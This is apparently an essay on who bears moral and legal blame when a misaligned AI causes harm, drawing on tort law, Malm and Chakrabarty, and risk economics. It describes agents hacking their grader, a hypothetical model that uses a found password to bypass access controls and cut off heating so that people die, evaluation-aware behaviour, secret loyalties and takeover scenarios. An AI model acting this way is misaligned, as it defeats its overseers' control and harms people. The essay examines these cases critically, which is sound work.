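A coal company's responsibility for a flood already runs through a long chain of events that no human controls. Burning coal releases CO2, the gas traps heat, ice melts and the sea rises. In *The progress of this storm*, a review of Malm's 2018 book of the same name, Angus quotes Malm as saying that people only reshuffle a few grains of sand, and that the rest is "an avalanche of chain reactions, which humans do nothing to bring about". Malm does not think this excuses anyone, since somebody decided to burn the coal.

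A misaligned AI would add a different kind of link to the causal chain, because it would compare possible actions and choose those that best served its goal. Seawater will run through a gap in a dyke, but it does not search for one, wait until the dyke is unguarded, or look for another way through when engineers close the gap. An AI seeking more computing power would try another method if the first were blocked. The AI agents in the Hugging Face incident of 2026 did something like this on a small scale when they tried to hack the program that was grading them.

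A developer may therefore know less than an oil company about how harm will happen, and still have a fair idea that it will. An amateur who plays chess against a strong program cannot predict its moves, because if he could he would play as well as it does, but he can predict that he will lose. Yudkowsky has long used chess to make this point about superintelligence, and it also applies to blame. A developer who says that nobody could have predicted what the system did may be right about its specific actions, but the harm may still have been predictable.

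### Intervening acts and dangerous animals

In English law, a new intervening act relieves an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility for a harm if it breaks the chain of causation between the wrongdoer's conduct and that harm. Ordinary winds and tides do not break the chain. *Causation in the Law* (1959), the classic account by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, says that a later human act normally does if it is free, deliberate and informed. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), a man had prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the first man's conviction for manslaughter because the second had made his own choice.

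A misaligned AI is an awkward case between the heroin user and the tide. Its act could be deliberate, since it would choose means to an end, and very well informed. It is harder to say whether the act would be free. No one would be forcing the system, but its developer's training would have produced the goals it acted on, even if only by accident, whereas the man who prepared the syringe had not made the other man want heroin.

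Even if an AI's act were as free as a human's, its developer might still be responsible, because courts sometimes hold people liable for the free acts of others when it was their job to prevent them. In 1962 several boys from a borstal (a young offenders' institution) slipped away at night from the officers supervising them on an island in Poole Harbour, took a yacht and damaged another one. The House of Lords decided in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970) that the government could be liable for the officers' carelessness. The boys had chosen to take the yacht, but the officers were there to prevent such an escape. A developer that undertakes to keep its models under control is in much the same position.

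The law on dangerous animals goes further because it does not require carelessness. Under the Animals Act 1971, which applies in England and Wales, anyone who keeps an animal of a dangerous species is liable for the damage it does, with a few exceptions. A species counts as dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in Britain and its adults either are likely to do severe damage unless restrained, or might never do any damage but would probably do severe damage if they did. The second possibility is also what many people fear from AI.

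The older common law was just as strict. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog ran barking at a circus elephant named Bullu, who chased it, knocked down a booth and injured a woman inside. The judge accepted that Bullu was no more dangerous than a cow, but the law classed elephants as a dangerous species, so the circus had to pay. Bullu chased the dog for reasons the circus had not given her, but this did not shift responsibility from the circus to her. AI developers have a weaker excuse in one respect, because their training produces whatever goals the model has, while a circus does not make its elephants.

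Under the Animals Act 1971, someone who loses an animal remains its keeper until another person becomes one. A similar rule for AI would keep a developer liable for a system that had copied itself onto other people's computers. It would work less well for open-weight models, because everyone who downloaded the model would look like a new keeper, and the developer might escape liability for copies it could no longer recall.

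Strict liability can require someone to pay compensation even when they are not to blame. A zoo that takes every reasonable precaution has done nothing wrong if a tiger escapes, but it still has to compensate the victim. The fossil-capital objection is an accusation of wrongdoing, so it needs an argument that the developers are at fault.

### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument that a machine's makers might not be to blame for what it does is Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). It starts from the traditional view that a machine's manufacturer or operator is responsible for what it does, which assumes that they can predict and control it. But a machine that goes on learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that its manufacturer could not have predicted even in principle. Matthias concludes that the manufacturer is then neither morally responsible nor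 liable. Since the machine isn't responsible either, no one is responsible for some of the harm. Society can stop using such machines, which Matthias dismisses as unrealistic, or accept this gap in responsibility.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in 2007. If a robot commits a war crime that its programmers and commanding officer neither ordered nor could have foreseen, he argued, it would be unfair to punish them and pointless to punish the robot, because it cannot suffer. He concluded from this gap in responsibility that it is wrong to use the weapons at all, whereas Matthias had thought it unrealistic to give up the machines he discussed.

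The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises Matthias as arguing that the less people can control a technology, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. On this principle, a company could reduce its responsibility by making its products harder to control. But we blame a drunk driver who hits someone, even though he has very little control over the car by then, because he gave up that control by drinking.

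This reply works only if someone knew, or should have known, that control was being given up. In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) asks about the harder case: who, if anyone, is responsible when an autonomous system causes harm that nobody foresaw. A harm can be unforeseen because no one could have foreseen it or because no one looked. Only the first kind clearly leaves a gap in responsibility, and as developers publish more about what they fear, it becomes harder to claim that a harm was unforeseeable.

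Other replies accept that the machines are unpredictable but deny that this matters as much as Matthias thought. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no special gap in responsibility, because holding someone responsible includes demanding an explanation and insisting on changes, and we can do both without proving that anyone could have predicted the accident. John Danaher had pointed out in 2016 that people also want someone to punish, and warned that they may pick a scapegoat if no one deserves it. Danaher's worry is a good reason to be careful about accusing AI executives, because an angry public could punish the most famous one whether or not he was guilty.

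The weakest step in Matthias's argument is his dismissal of the alternative, which is to go without learning machines. If people cannot choose whether to have them, then perhaps nobody is responsible for having them. But whoever can decide not to release a system is responsible for releasing it, and for accepting that its behaviour is unpredictable. The benefits of ordinary software in 2004 made that choice easy to defend, but it is much harder to defend for a system whose own makers say it might be catastrophic.

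### A release after warnings

Suppose a developer's safety team reports that a new model sometimes bypasses access controls that prevent it from finishing a task. The team recommends a delay. The managers release the model on schedule, with an added instruction to respect access controls. An electricity supplier then uses it to cut the cost of peak-hour power. On a freezing night in January, the model finds a maintenance password in an old email, logs in to the system that controls customers' heat pumps, and switches off forty thousand of them for five hours. The supplier saves a lot of money, and nine elderly people die.

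The model, and no human, chose the shutdown, at least in the sense that the model picked it over other ways of reducing demand. The managers had never thought about heat pumps, the supplier had only asked for lower costs, and the engineer who emailed the password years earlier had been careless about something else.

The managers' best defence is that nobody could have foreseen how the harm would come about, but courts do not usually require that much foresight. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went down with a lamp, and when it fell the vapour exploded and badly burned one of them. The explosion was a freak event, but anyone could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a paraffin lamp, and the House of Lords held that this was enough for liability.

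In the heat pump case, the safety team had foreseen that the model would enter systems without permission. Whether the deaths also count as foreseen depends on how broadly the team described the danger. If its report mentioned physical equipment, the managers would have almost no excuse. If it mentioned only stolen data, they could reasonably say that deaths from cold were a different kind of harm, although one might still ask why they had not considered what else the model could access.

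Small changes to the story can change who is to blame. If the team had tested the model thoroughly and found nothing wrong, the managers would have been unlucky, and Matthias's argument would fit them well. If the supplier had removed the access controls to save time, it would share the blame and might deserve most of it. If the supplier had retrained an open-weight model to ignore such controls, the original developer would be much further from the harm, though it would still have to explain why it had published a model so easy to alter.

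Changing what the model is like has much less effect. If scientists proved the next day that the model was conscious and had understood that people would die, we would have a reason to condemn the model. But the managers would be no less guilty, because they would have done the same things with the same knowledge. A woman who hires a killer is no less a murderer because he is one too. The AI's agency could therefore add a culprit without removing any. People may expect blame to be divided because compensation has to be, since the victims' families should not receive it twice.

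### Malm on things without intentions

In *The Progress of This Storm*, Malm criticizes Bruno Latour and the "new materialists" for attributing agency to objects as well as people. Malm reserves it for beings that can form intentions. Angus quotes his conclusion that "agency cannot be found in inanimate matter but may still appear among human collectives". Malm also objects on political grounds, because if coal and steam engines are agents, the mill owner becomes one agent among many and the people who chose steam are harder to blame.

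Malm was writing about things like coal, which lacks agency because it does not aim at anything. Read literally, his claim also rules out AI, since computer chips are inanimate matter, but it is not obvious that a system lacks agency if it represents an outcome, works out how to reach it and changes its plan when something gets in the way. Philosophers disagree about whether that amounts to an intention. Daniel Dennett thought that a system has intentions if treating it as having them is a reliable way to predict what it will do, and by that standard a capable AI agent has many. John Searle thought that a computer program only manipulates symbols and cannot mean anything by them, so its "intentions" exist only in the minds of the people watching it. Malm's allowance for human collectives does not settle the question, because a trade union has intentions only through its members.

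Intuition is a poor guide to whether an AI can take the blame from its makers. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) reports six experiments in which people favoured the human species, denying robots humanlike capacities simply because they were not biological. People who are sure that no machine could have an intention may be showing the same preference, so what AI is made of should not settle the question.

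Malm's view probably does not hold for a sufficiently goal-directed AI, but he would lose very little by conceding this. His rule was meant to stop people from shifting blame onto machines, and the makers of such an AI remain responsible whether or not it is an agent. If it is not an agent, it is a dangerous product, and they answer for it as manufacturers do. If it is an agent, they are responsible for it as the borstal officers were for the boys, and unlike the officers, they also trained it.

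### Legal personhood

Giving AI systems legal personhood could help their developers avoid blame. On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV spoke to AI scientists and other experts at the Vatican. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* reports that he described machines as tools, not persons, and warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility". He said people who suffered harm would have to confront "a faceless entity". AFP's *ローマ教皇、AIに法的人格や権利を与えるべきではないと主張* (2026), a Japanese report on the speech, adds that he wanted the humans who develop AI agents to bear clear responsibility for what the agents do.

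The Pope's warning applies to a proposal that politicians have already considered. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for repairing any damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the next year, and the Commission did not take up the idea. A robot has only the money someone gives it, so a company could register its AI as a person, put a thousand euros in its account and leave victims to sue the AI instead of the company.

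Companies are legal persons too, and their shareholders normally lose only what they invested. Courts still punish directors who break the law themselves, so legal personhood need not remove human responsibility. A legislature could require every AI with legal status to carry enough insurance and still hold its developer liable. Some supporters of AI rights are concerned instead with preventing conflict between AIs and humans. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued in 2024 that an AI able to own property and make contracts would have more to gain from trading with humans than from fighting them. They may be right, but a developer could not use this argument to disclaim damage its system had already done.

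The Pope's conclusion does not depend on his claim that machines are only tools. If an AI were persuasive and seemed conscious, a company would be more tempted to say "the system decided", but the decision to release it would be just as much its managers' own. His first point to the scientists, that the future of AI is not predetermined, may matter more for the fossil-capital objection, because people can be held responsible only for what they could have done differently.

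### Capitalism as the misaligned agent

Lovely's friends on the left call capitalism the real misaligned superintelligence. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang had made a similar argument in a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News. He began with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the whole world with strawberry fields. He thought Silicon Valley's executives had imagined a monster that behaved like their own companies, which pursue growth just as single-mindedly and cannot step back to ask whether it is a good goal. The novelist Charles Stross called corporations "slow AIs" in a talk the same year.

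Companies resemble AI systems in some respects. A company can pursue a goal that none of its employees hold, and replacing them rarely changes that goal, since a chief executive who stops caring about profit will soon lose the job. Companies also learn to pass tests without doing what the tests were meant to ensure. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. AI researchers fear that a misaligned model will similarly behave well only when it detects that it is being evaluated.

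A company acts through people, who can leak documents, go on strike or refuse an order. It also needs customers and workers, so it would gain nothing from a world without them. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that AI is just as dependent on people, who run the mines, power stations and chip factories that keep it going. They expect each major step towards automating these industries to give humans another chance to intervene. This describes the present well, but their argument implies that the dependence would end if those industries no longer needed people. Capitalism, at least as Marx understood it, could not survive the same change.

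Capitalism as a whole is also much less like an agent than a company is. At Volkswagen, people met and made plans. The world economy has prices, laws and habits, but nothing in it compares possible futures and selects one for the whole. It can push millions of people in the same direction without a plan. A misaligned AI could have a plan, hide it, and change it in response to what its opponents did. Chiang has since said that most fears about AI are really fears about how capitalism will use it. That is probably true of the fear of losing one's job to a machine, but it is less convincing for a system that escapes its owners' control.

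The analogy is awkward for Malm's side because, if capitalism is the agent, executives can say that the system made them do it, much as others blame human nature or a disobedient AI. Marx largely accepted this about individual capitalists, as Sharp observed, whereas Malm names mill owners. The two views can be reconciled, as with the borstal boys and their officers. Competition may explain why AI companies race, but a person who knows what the race might lead to can still be at fault for taking part.

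### Whether a common enemy would unite humanity

A non-human opponent might also change the argument by turning humanity into a group that could act. Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, argued in *The Concept of the Political* (1932) that a political group exists only where people distinguish friends from enemies whom they might have to fight and kill. He concluded that humanity is not a political group because it has no enemy, "at least not on this planet". In his view, a state that claims to fight for humanity is fighting other human beings and uses the word to deny that they belong to it. Schmitt and Malm were at opposite ends of politics, but both suspected that people who speak for humanity are concealing narrower interests.

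CO2 could never be humanity's enemy in Schmitt's sense, so Chakrabarty's "we" faces a catastrophe without an enemy. A misaligned AI is a better candidate, though it fails on a strict reading of Schmitt, because he describes enemies as organised groups of people. But he also wrote that humanity has no enemy, at least on this planet, which suggests he left some room for exceptions. An intelligent agent trying to kill everyone would be a reasonable one.

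Psychologists have tested a much milder version of this idea. *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced* (Jackson, Gray and Castelo, 2020) compares robot workers to the aliens in the film *Independence Day*, whose attack makes the people of Earth forget their differences. The article popularises six studies from *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020), published in *American Psychologist*. The researchers predicted that thinking about robots would make people feel closer to all other humans, an attitude they call panhumanism, and that this would reduce prejudice against people of other races, religions, nationalities and sexual orientations.

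| Study | Participants | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181 | Answered a survey | More anxiety about robots went with less prejudice (correlations of −0.16 to −0.25) |
| 2 | 323 | Read that robots were taking jobs, or that they were a fad | Slightly less prejudice after the first article (*d* = 0.19 to 0.22) |
| 3 | 599 | Rated other groups for roles such as doctor or son-in-law, with or without a robot on the list | Ratings 7.7 points higher, out of 100, with the robot |
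| 4 | 729 | Shared out bonuses in an imaginary community, with or without robots | Black workers got $1.29 less than white ones with robots present, and $4.67 less without |
| 5 | 583 | Wrote about robots, an anxious moment or breakfast | More panhumanism after writing about robots; no overall change in prejudice |
| 6 | 607 | Read a text about robots, or about people | More panhumanism; ratings of other groups 5.2 points higher |

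Pooling all their studies, Jackson and colleagues estimate a *d* of 0.26, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by how much individuals typically vary. This means that the average person who had been thinking about robots was less prejudiced than about 60 per cent of the people who had not, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

The studies vary in quality. In the first, the psychologists subtracted each person's own average from their answers before running the main analysis. Someone who scores above their average on robots must then score below it on something else, which tends to produce a negative relationship whatever people feel. In the third, an immigrant may have seemed a better son-in-law only by comparison with a humanoid robot. The text in the sixth asked people to consider how they might feel about other humans if robots became more common,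 which hinted fairly clearly at the expected answer. The fourth study's result is harder to dismiss because participants divided up money, though the money was imaginary and the result for Asian workers alone was not statistically significant.

There seems to be no close replication, and the most similar study found the opposite effect. In *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies*, Xu, Zhang and Yu (2025) adapted the two news articles from the second study for 400 people on a Chinese survey platform. Participants named someone from inside or outside a group they belonged to and rated how willing they would be to help that person. Reading that robots would take human jobs made no difference to their willingness to help someone in their own group, but lowered their willingness to help an outsider from 4.26 to 3.76 (*d* of about 0.29), a change roughly as large as the American effect.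 In another experiment, Xu and colleagues measured panhumanism directly and found that it did not explain the result. They suggest that robots may bring people together when they are merely noticeable, but not when they are an obvious threat.

Research on jobs supports the gloomier finding. *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2020) reports 12 studies with more than 31,000 people, in which those who worried more about automation viewed immigrants more negatively. In the last experiment, automation led people to discriminate more against immigrants when deciding on layoffs. Even Jackson and colleagues found that, across 37 countries over 42 years, explicit prejudice grew more where automation was fastest, partly because of unemployment. The researchers think that people may unite against robots when they see them as a rival group, but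 turn on each other when they see automation as making jobs scarce.

None of these participants faced a machine that was trying to kill them, so the experiments cannot rule out the *Independence Day* effect, but they do make it unwise to rely on it. Covid was also a non-human threat to everybody, and Xu and colleagues cite research finding that the pandemic increased distrust between Black and white Americans.

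The film's aliens arrived from space already armed, but a misaligned AI powerful enough to be humanity's enemy does not exist yet, and governments still have to decide whether to let companies build AI that powerful. By the time such an enemy existed, it might be too late to unite against it. Until then, the people who want to prevent it have human opponents: companies that want to go on building, governments that want to build powerful AI first, and a few people who would welcome being replaced by it. Schmitt's suspicion fully applies at this stage. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre to stop a dangerous training run, it would certainly say it was acting for humanity, and China would have good reason to question its right to do so.

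## Whether a misaligned AI would threaten everyone alike

A government's claim to act for humanity is more credible if the danger threatens everyone. But the third premise of the fossil-capital objection is that climate change harms people unequally. Debate over this premise has mostly been about "lifeboats", meaning ways for the rich to escape a catastrophe that others cannot. A misaligned AI might leave the rich no escape. Still, some of the disasters that people fear from AI would spare a few, and even people who face the same danger can have very different reasons for risking it.

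### The lifeboat exchange

Near the end of his 2009 essay, Chakrabarty accepts that some people will gain from climate change for a time. But he writes in the Eurozine text that while the rich can escape a crisis of capitalism, climate change leaves them "no lifeboats". As evidence, he cites a drought in Australia and recent fires in wealthy neighbourhoods of California.

Malm and Hornborg replied that the rich would have lifeboats for as long as human societies existed. They compared the effects of Hurricane Katrina on black and white neighbourhoods in New Orleans, of Hurricane Sandy on Haiti and Manhattan, and of rising seas on Bangladesh and the Netherlands. In each pair, the same hazard is much worse for the poorer people. Jessica Barnes, one of several scholars who took their side, also doubted the Californian example, because a fire is probably less devastating for a household with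 insurance, fire protection and a car to flee in.

In 2016 Chakrabarty replied that his critics had misunderstood him. He had meant that the rich could not escape the crisis, not that it would affect everyone in the same way, and he agreed that "for now and in the immediate future" it falls more heavily on poor nations and on the poor in rich ones. His argument is about what happens if nobody stops the warming. A mass extinction caused by runaway warming would harm the rich too. A collapse of the human population would hurt the poor much more, but it would also deprive capitalism of cheap labour. The rich also have descendants who would be affected, and when the climate scientist James Hansen wrote *Storms for My Grandchildren*, he was thinking of his own grandchildren in America, not of children in India or China. Chakrabarty found it ironic that scholars on the left agreed with those rich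 people who expect to buy their way out of any amount of warming.

Chakrabarty also asked why rich nations would act on climate change if only the poor suffered, since they have never been known for altruism. This is his weakest argument, because rich nations have done so little that their behaviour fits the claim that the rich will have lifeboats about equally well. Otherwise the two sides are mostly talking about different periods. Malm and Hornborg are right about the storms and floods that people face now, and Chakrabarty is right that money would offer little protection on a planet where harvests kept failing. Neither side says how much warming it would take before money stopped helping.

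AI changes the point about cheap labour the most. Chakrabarty assumes that the rich need other people to work for them, which gives them a selfish reason to care whether those people survive. If machines could farm, build, nurse and stand guard, that reason would disappear.

### Extinction

If a misaligned AI killed every human, the claim that the rich will have lifeboats would be false. Some rich people own bunkers or remote estates that might help against a danger that passes, such as nuclear fallout or an epidemic. These would be much less useful against an agent that could search for survivors and had a reason to do so. Owning the company that built the AI would not help, because a system that had escaped its owners' control would have no reason to spare them.

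The deaths might still come in an unequal order. Suppose an AI released a disease that killed 95 per cent of the population in a month. People with stored food, private doctors and houses far from any city would probably survive at higher rates. They would lose this advantage only if the AI went on to kill them as well, so a catastrophe that stopped just short of extinction could be very unequal.

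Misaligned AI is a more personal danger to the rich than climate change because it could kill them within their own lifetimes. Chakrabarty had to invoke the grandchildren of the rich, because a wealthy person of sixty can expect to die in comfort however badly the next century goes. If AI caused extinction within a decade or two, it would kill many of the executives who had built it. This ought to make them more careful than oil executives, and perhaps it does, but they are still building AI.

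### Losing control and surviving

People could also survive but lose control of their future. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen without any AI seizing power. Its premise is that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to labour, and consumers, who mostly earn their money by working, account for around 70 per cent of spending. Governments need workers to tax, and soldiers and police who are willing to obey.

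AI could remove these needs one at a time. A company that let AI make its decisions would beat a company that waited for human managers, and a country that automated its army would worry its neighbours into doing the same. A government funded by taxes from AI companies might come to resemble an oil state, which can neglect its citizens because it does not depend on their taxes. In this scenario the economy and the state become misaligned, even though each AI system might do exactly what its owner asked. A single misaligned AI that took power and let people live could produce much the same result.

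Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, through shares, state benefits or a basic income, while AI systems make more and more of the decisions that matter. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Neither degree would affect everyone alike. People who owned shares in AI companies would have their own income, while others would depend on a government that no longer needed them. A poor country with no AI companies would have no AI profits to tax, so its government might have nothing to distribute. If the price of land and energy rose, the poor would go hungry first. Owning shares, living in a country with AI profits to tax, and being able to afford food are all lifeboats in Malm and Hornborg's sense.

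Money might not buy the rich any control. Kulveit and his colleagues argue that a great deal of power could pass to the AI systems themselves, whereas most of the debate, they note, is about AI concentrating power in a small group of people. AI would do too much work, too quickly, for its owners to supervise, and owners who insisted on supervising it would lose business to those who did not. Even politicians might no longer make the important decisions. The powerful would lose the most political influence, since a farm labourer in a dictatorship has hardly any to lose, but the poor would suffer the greatest loss of food and shelter. Kulveit and his colleagues think the process could end in extinction, in which case wealth would have protected the rich only temporarily.

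*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose their power. Mass unemployment, a financial crisis or a revolt might well interrupt that progress. If the process stopped halfway, many people could be left without work while a few human owners remained in charge, and the harm would be very unequal.

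### A takeover by a few people

In the remaining outcome, a few people use AI to take control and keep it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes how this could happen. People who seize a country have always needed help from soldiers, officials and engineers, some of whom may refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove this obstacle. Heads of state or of companies could staff institutions with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone at an AI developer could train a secret loyalty into a model, which the army might then buy without knowing about it. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup and design weapons for it.

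After an AI-enabled coup, exposure would be extremely unequal, because the people who controlled the AI would have nothing to fear from it as long as it obeyed them. Most rich people would not be among them, and a billionaire with no influence over the AI could be almost as helpless as anyone else. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when the state arrested him in 2003, and he still spent ten years in prison. Malm and Hornborg expect wealth to protect a whole class of people from climate change, but control of the AI might protect only a dozen.

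An AI that openly obeys its makers is not misaligned, even if they use it to do harm. A secretly loyal model is a mixed case, because it would serve the person who planted the loyalty but work against the company that sold it and the army that bought it. That person could also be wrong about whom the model served. A would-be dictator who relied on a misaligned AI would have no protection from it, but he would act as though he did and might take risks he would otherwise refuse.

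The harm is therefore shared equally only if everyone dies. The third premise fails for that outcome, which the best-known warnings describe, and holds for the others, at least for a time. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely each outcome is, so the premise cannot be called simply true or false of AI.

### Who gains from the gamble

Sharing a risk equally does not make it fair. If a taxi driver speeds to earn a bonus for arriving early, he and his passenger face the same chance of dying in a crash, but only he is paid for it.

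One supporter of the Statement on Superintelligence signed it because they believed the whole world would share the risks while the benefits would go mainly to the United States, China or both. In the signatory's view, whichever country built superintelligence first would stop the others from following, much as the first nuclear powers did with the non-proliferation treaty. It might then offer them a little money and technology in return for cooperation. The signatory might have accepted some risk for a superintelligence that benefited everyone. When a reader objected that a superintelligence might not obey any country, the signatory agreed that losing control was the main danger, but said the argument addressed what would happen if the companies kept control.

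Economists have a standard way to assess how much risk a benefit is worth. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) applies it to AI, and an earlier working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), gives the formulas in full. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines a society that can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent but brings a 1 per cent chance that the AI kills everyone. He made up the 1 per cent figure to illustrate the trade-off.

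The answer depends on what a year of life is worth. American estimates put it at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's annual consumption of $40,000. At a 1 per cent annual risk, one more year of AI therefore costs the equivalent of 6 per cent of a year's consumption and gains 10 per cent, so society should run it. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them and extra consumption matters less. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. If the risk were 2 per cent a year, the cost would be 12 per cent from the start, and society should never run the AI.

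How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, people tire of it slowly, and society should run the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent. Jones finds the more cautious values of γ more plausible, and with these even infinite consumption has a limited value. In a second model, where society takes the whole risk at once, a γ of 2 means it should accept at most a 7.1 per cent chance of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption.

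Longer lives raise the highest acceptable risk much more than extra money does. If AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived to 200 on average, the highest acceptable risk with 10 per cent growth would rise from 4.9 to 29 per cent. Jones explains that extra years of life are "in the same units" as the risk of losing one's life, so their value does not diminish the way the value of extra money does.

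*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Altman, Amodei and Musk have mentioned a chance of catastrophe of about 10 to 25 per cent. On Jones's more cautious assumptions, no amount of money would justify a risk that high, but doubling the human lifespan might. This fits the medical hopes that drew Amodei to AI.

### One nurse and one engineer

Jones treats everyone in his models as identical, with the same gain and the same risk, so the number of people cancels out of his equation and one representative person can decide for all of them. This simplification is sensible for asking whether AI is worth the risk to society as a whole, but it leaves out who gets the benefits.

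His formula also applies to people who gain different amounts. When γ is 2, a person's wellbeing is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is their consumption as a multiple of the American average and death counts as zero. An average American scores 6, and nobody can score more than 7, however rich. A gamble is worth taking if the chance of surviving it, multiplied by the score afterwards, is higher than the current score.

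Suppose that a nurse and an engineer each consume $40,000 a year, and the engineer owns shares in an AI company. The company releases a system with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. If everyone survives, the engineer can consume $4 million a year and the nurse $44,000. Suppose also that each person's welfare scores 6 now and 0 if they die, and that the extra consumption would raise the engineer's score to 6.99 and the nurse's to 6.09. With the 5 per cent risk included, the engineer's expected score rises from 6 to 6.64 (0.95 × 6.99), while the nurse's falls to 5.79 (0.95 × 6.09). On this scoring, the engineer should accept any risk up to 14.2 per cent, and the nurse should refuse any risk above 1.5 per cent.

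Suppose there are 99 nurses and one engineer. Average consumption would roughly double, to about $84,000, and a representative person with that income should accept a risk of up to 8 per cent. By that measure the release would look like a good decision, even though 99 people in 100 would be worse off in expectation and the total of everyone's scores would fall from 600 to 579. If the engineer had to divide the gains equally, all 100 people should agree to the same 5 per cent risk. So whether the gamble is reasonable for most people depends on who owns the company as well as how dangerous the AI is.

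Jones concludes that the poor should be more willing than the rich to risk their lives for a higher standard of living, because an extra dollar is worth more to them. The table applies his formula to two more people, a worker on half the average and a founder who is already rich, and leaves out any growth that would have happened without AI.

| Person | Consumption now | If the gamble succeeds | Highest acceptable risk, γ = 2 | Highest acceptable risk, γ = 1 |
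|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | $40,000 | $44,000 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Engineer | $40,000 | $4 million | 14.2% | 43.4% |
| Low-paid worker | $20,000 | $40,000 | 16.7% | 11.6% |
| Rich founder | $4 million | $400 million | 0.14% | 30.3% |

With a γ of 2, the founder should refuse almost any risk, because more wealth would add so little to his life. If founders are willing to take a 10 per cent risk, money probably isn't their reason. They may want power, fame, a cure for ageing, or to be the person who built the AI. The entrepreneurs who design AI may also tolerate more risk than the average person, as Jones says in *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

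The low-paid worker's willingness to accept the risk depends on the model's assumption that AI will double his income, which no company has promised him. If his consumption rose by only a tenth, like the nurse's, he should refuse any risk above about 3.5 per cent.

The formula does not work for much lower incomes. It gives a score below zero to anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year, which would mean that death was preferable. A large part of the world's population lives on less than that and plainly wants to go on living. Jones fitted the formula to average Americans, so it is little help in judging what risks a farmer in Malawi should accept.

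### Whether the public accepts the risk

A risk imposed on other people is easier to justify if they agree to it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and 64 per cent thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 per cent of respondents said never and 34 per cent said only after confirmation that it was safe. Only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development.

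The institute behind the first survey campaigns for a ban, so it is useful to compare its results with other surveys. The AI Policy Institute (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 and tested whether different wordings changed their preferences. A majority preferred measures to deploy AI safely over both an outright ban and leaving the companies alone. The two surveys are compatible because most respondents in each wanted safety to come first and did not want to give up AI for good.

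People respond more favourably to questions about AI in general. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked Americans whether it would be wrong to create AI regardless of the potential benefits, and 49.5 per cent disagreed. On a separate question, 46.2 per cent rejected the view that humanity should not have the power to create it. But many people would have been thinking of chatbots and medical scans, and someone can welcome those while opposing a machine that outperforms every human.

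*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In it, 27 per cent said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. The title goes too far in saying that these voters don't care. People who are struggling with rent may put the cost of living first without agreeing to let a company risk their lives, and some may think that voting would make no difference. The Future of Life Institute (2025) also found resignation rather than consent, since a majority expected someone to develop superhuman AI although most did not want it under present conditions.

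Many people may not have thought about the risk at all. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, asks people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a hundred years. It counts them as aware if they mention AI, robots or computers without prompting, and 34 per cent of Americans have done so. The rest might well worry about AI if a pollster raised it, but they can hardly have consented to a risk that did not come to mind.

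None of these pollsters asked what chance of death people would accept for a given benefit, which is the question Jones's model addresses. They also surveyed only Americans, about 4 per cent of the people whom extinction would kill. The other 96 per cent include the poor people who, on Jones's reasoning, might be most willing to accept the risk, and the people least likely to benefit. The surveys do show that hardly any Americans want AI developed quickly with little regulation, as the companies were doing in 2025.

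### People who would welcome a successor

Jones's model treats extinction as a large number of individual deaths. He notes that many people think it would be worse than that, because nobody would be left to carry on. A few technologists think it could be better than that, because AI would carry on instead.

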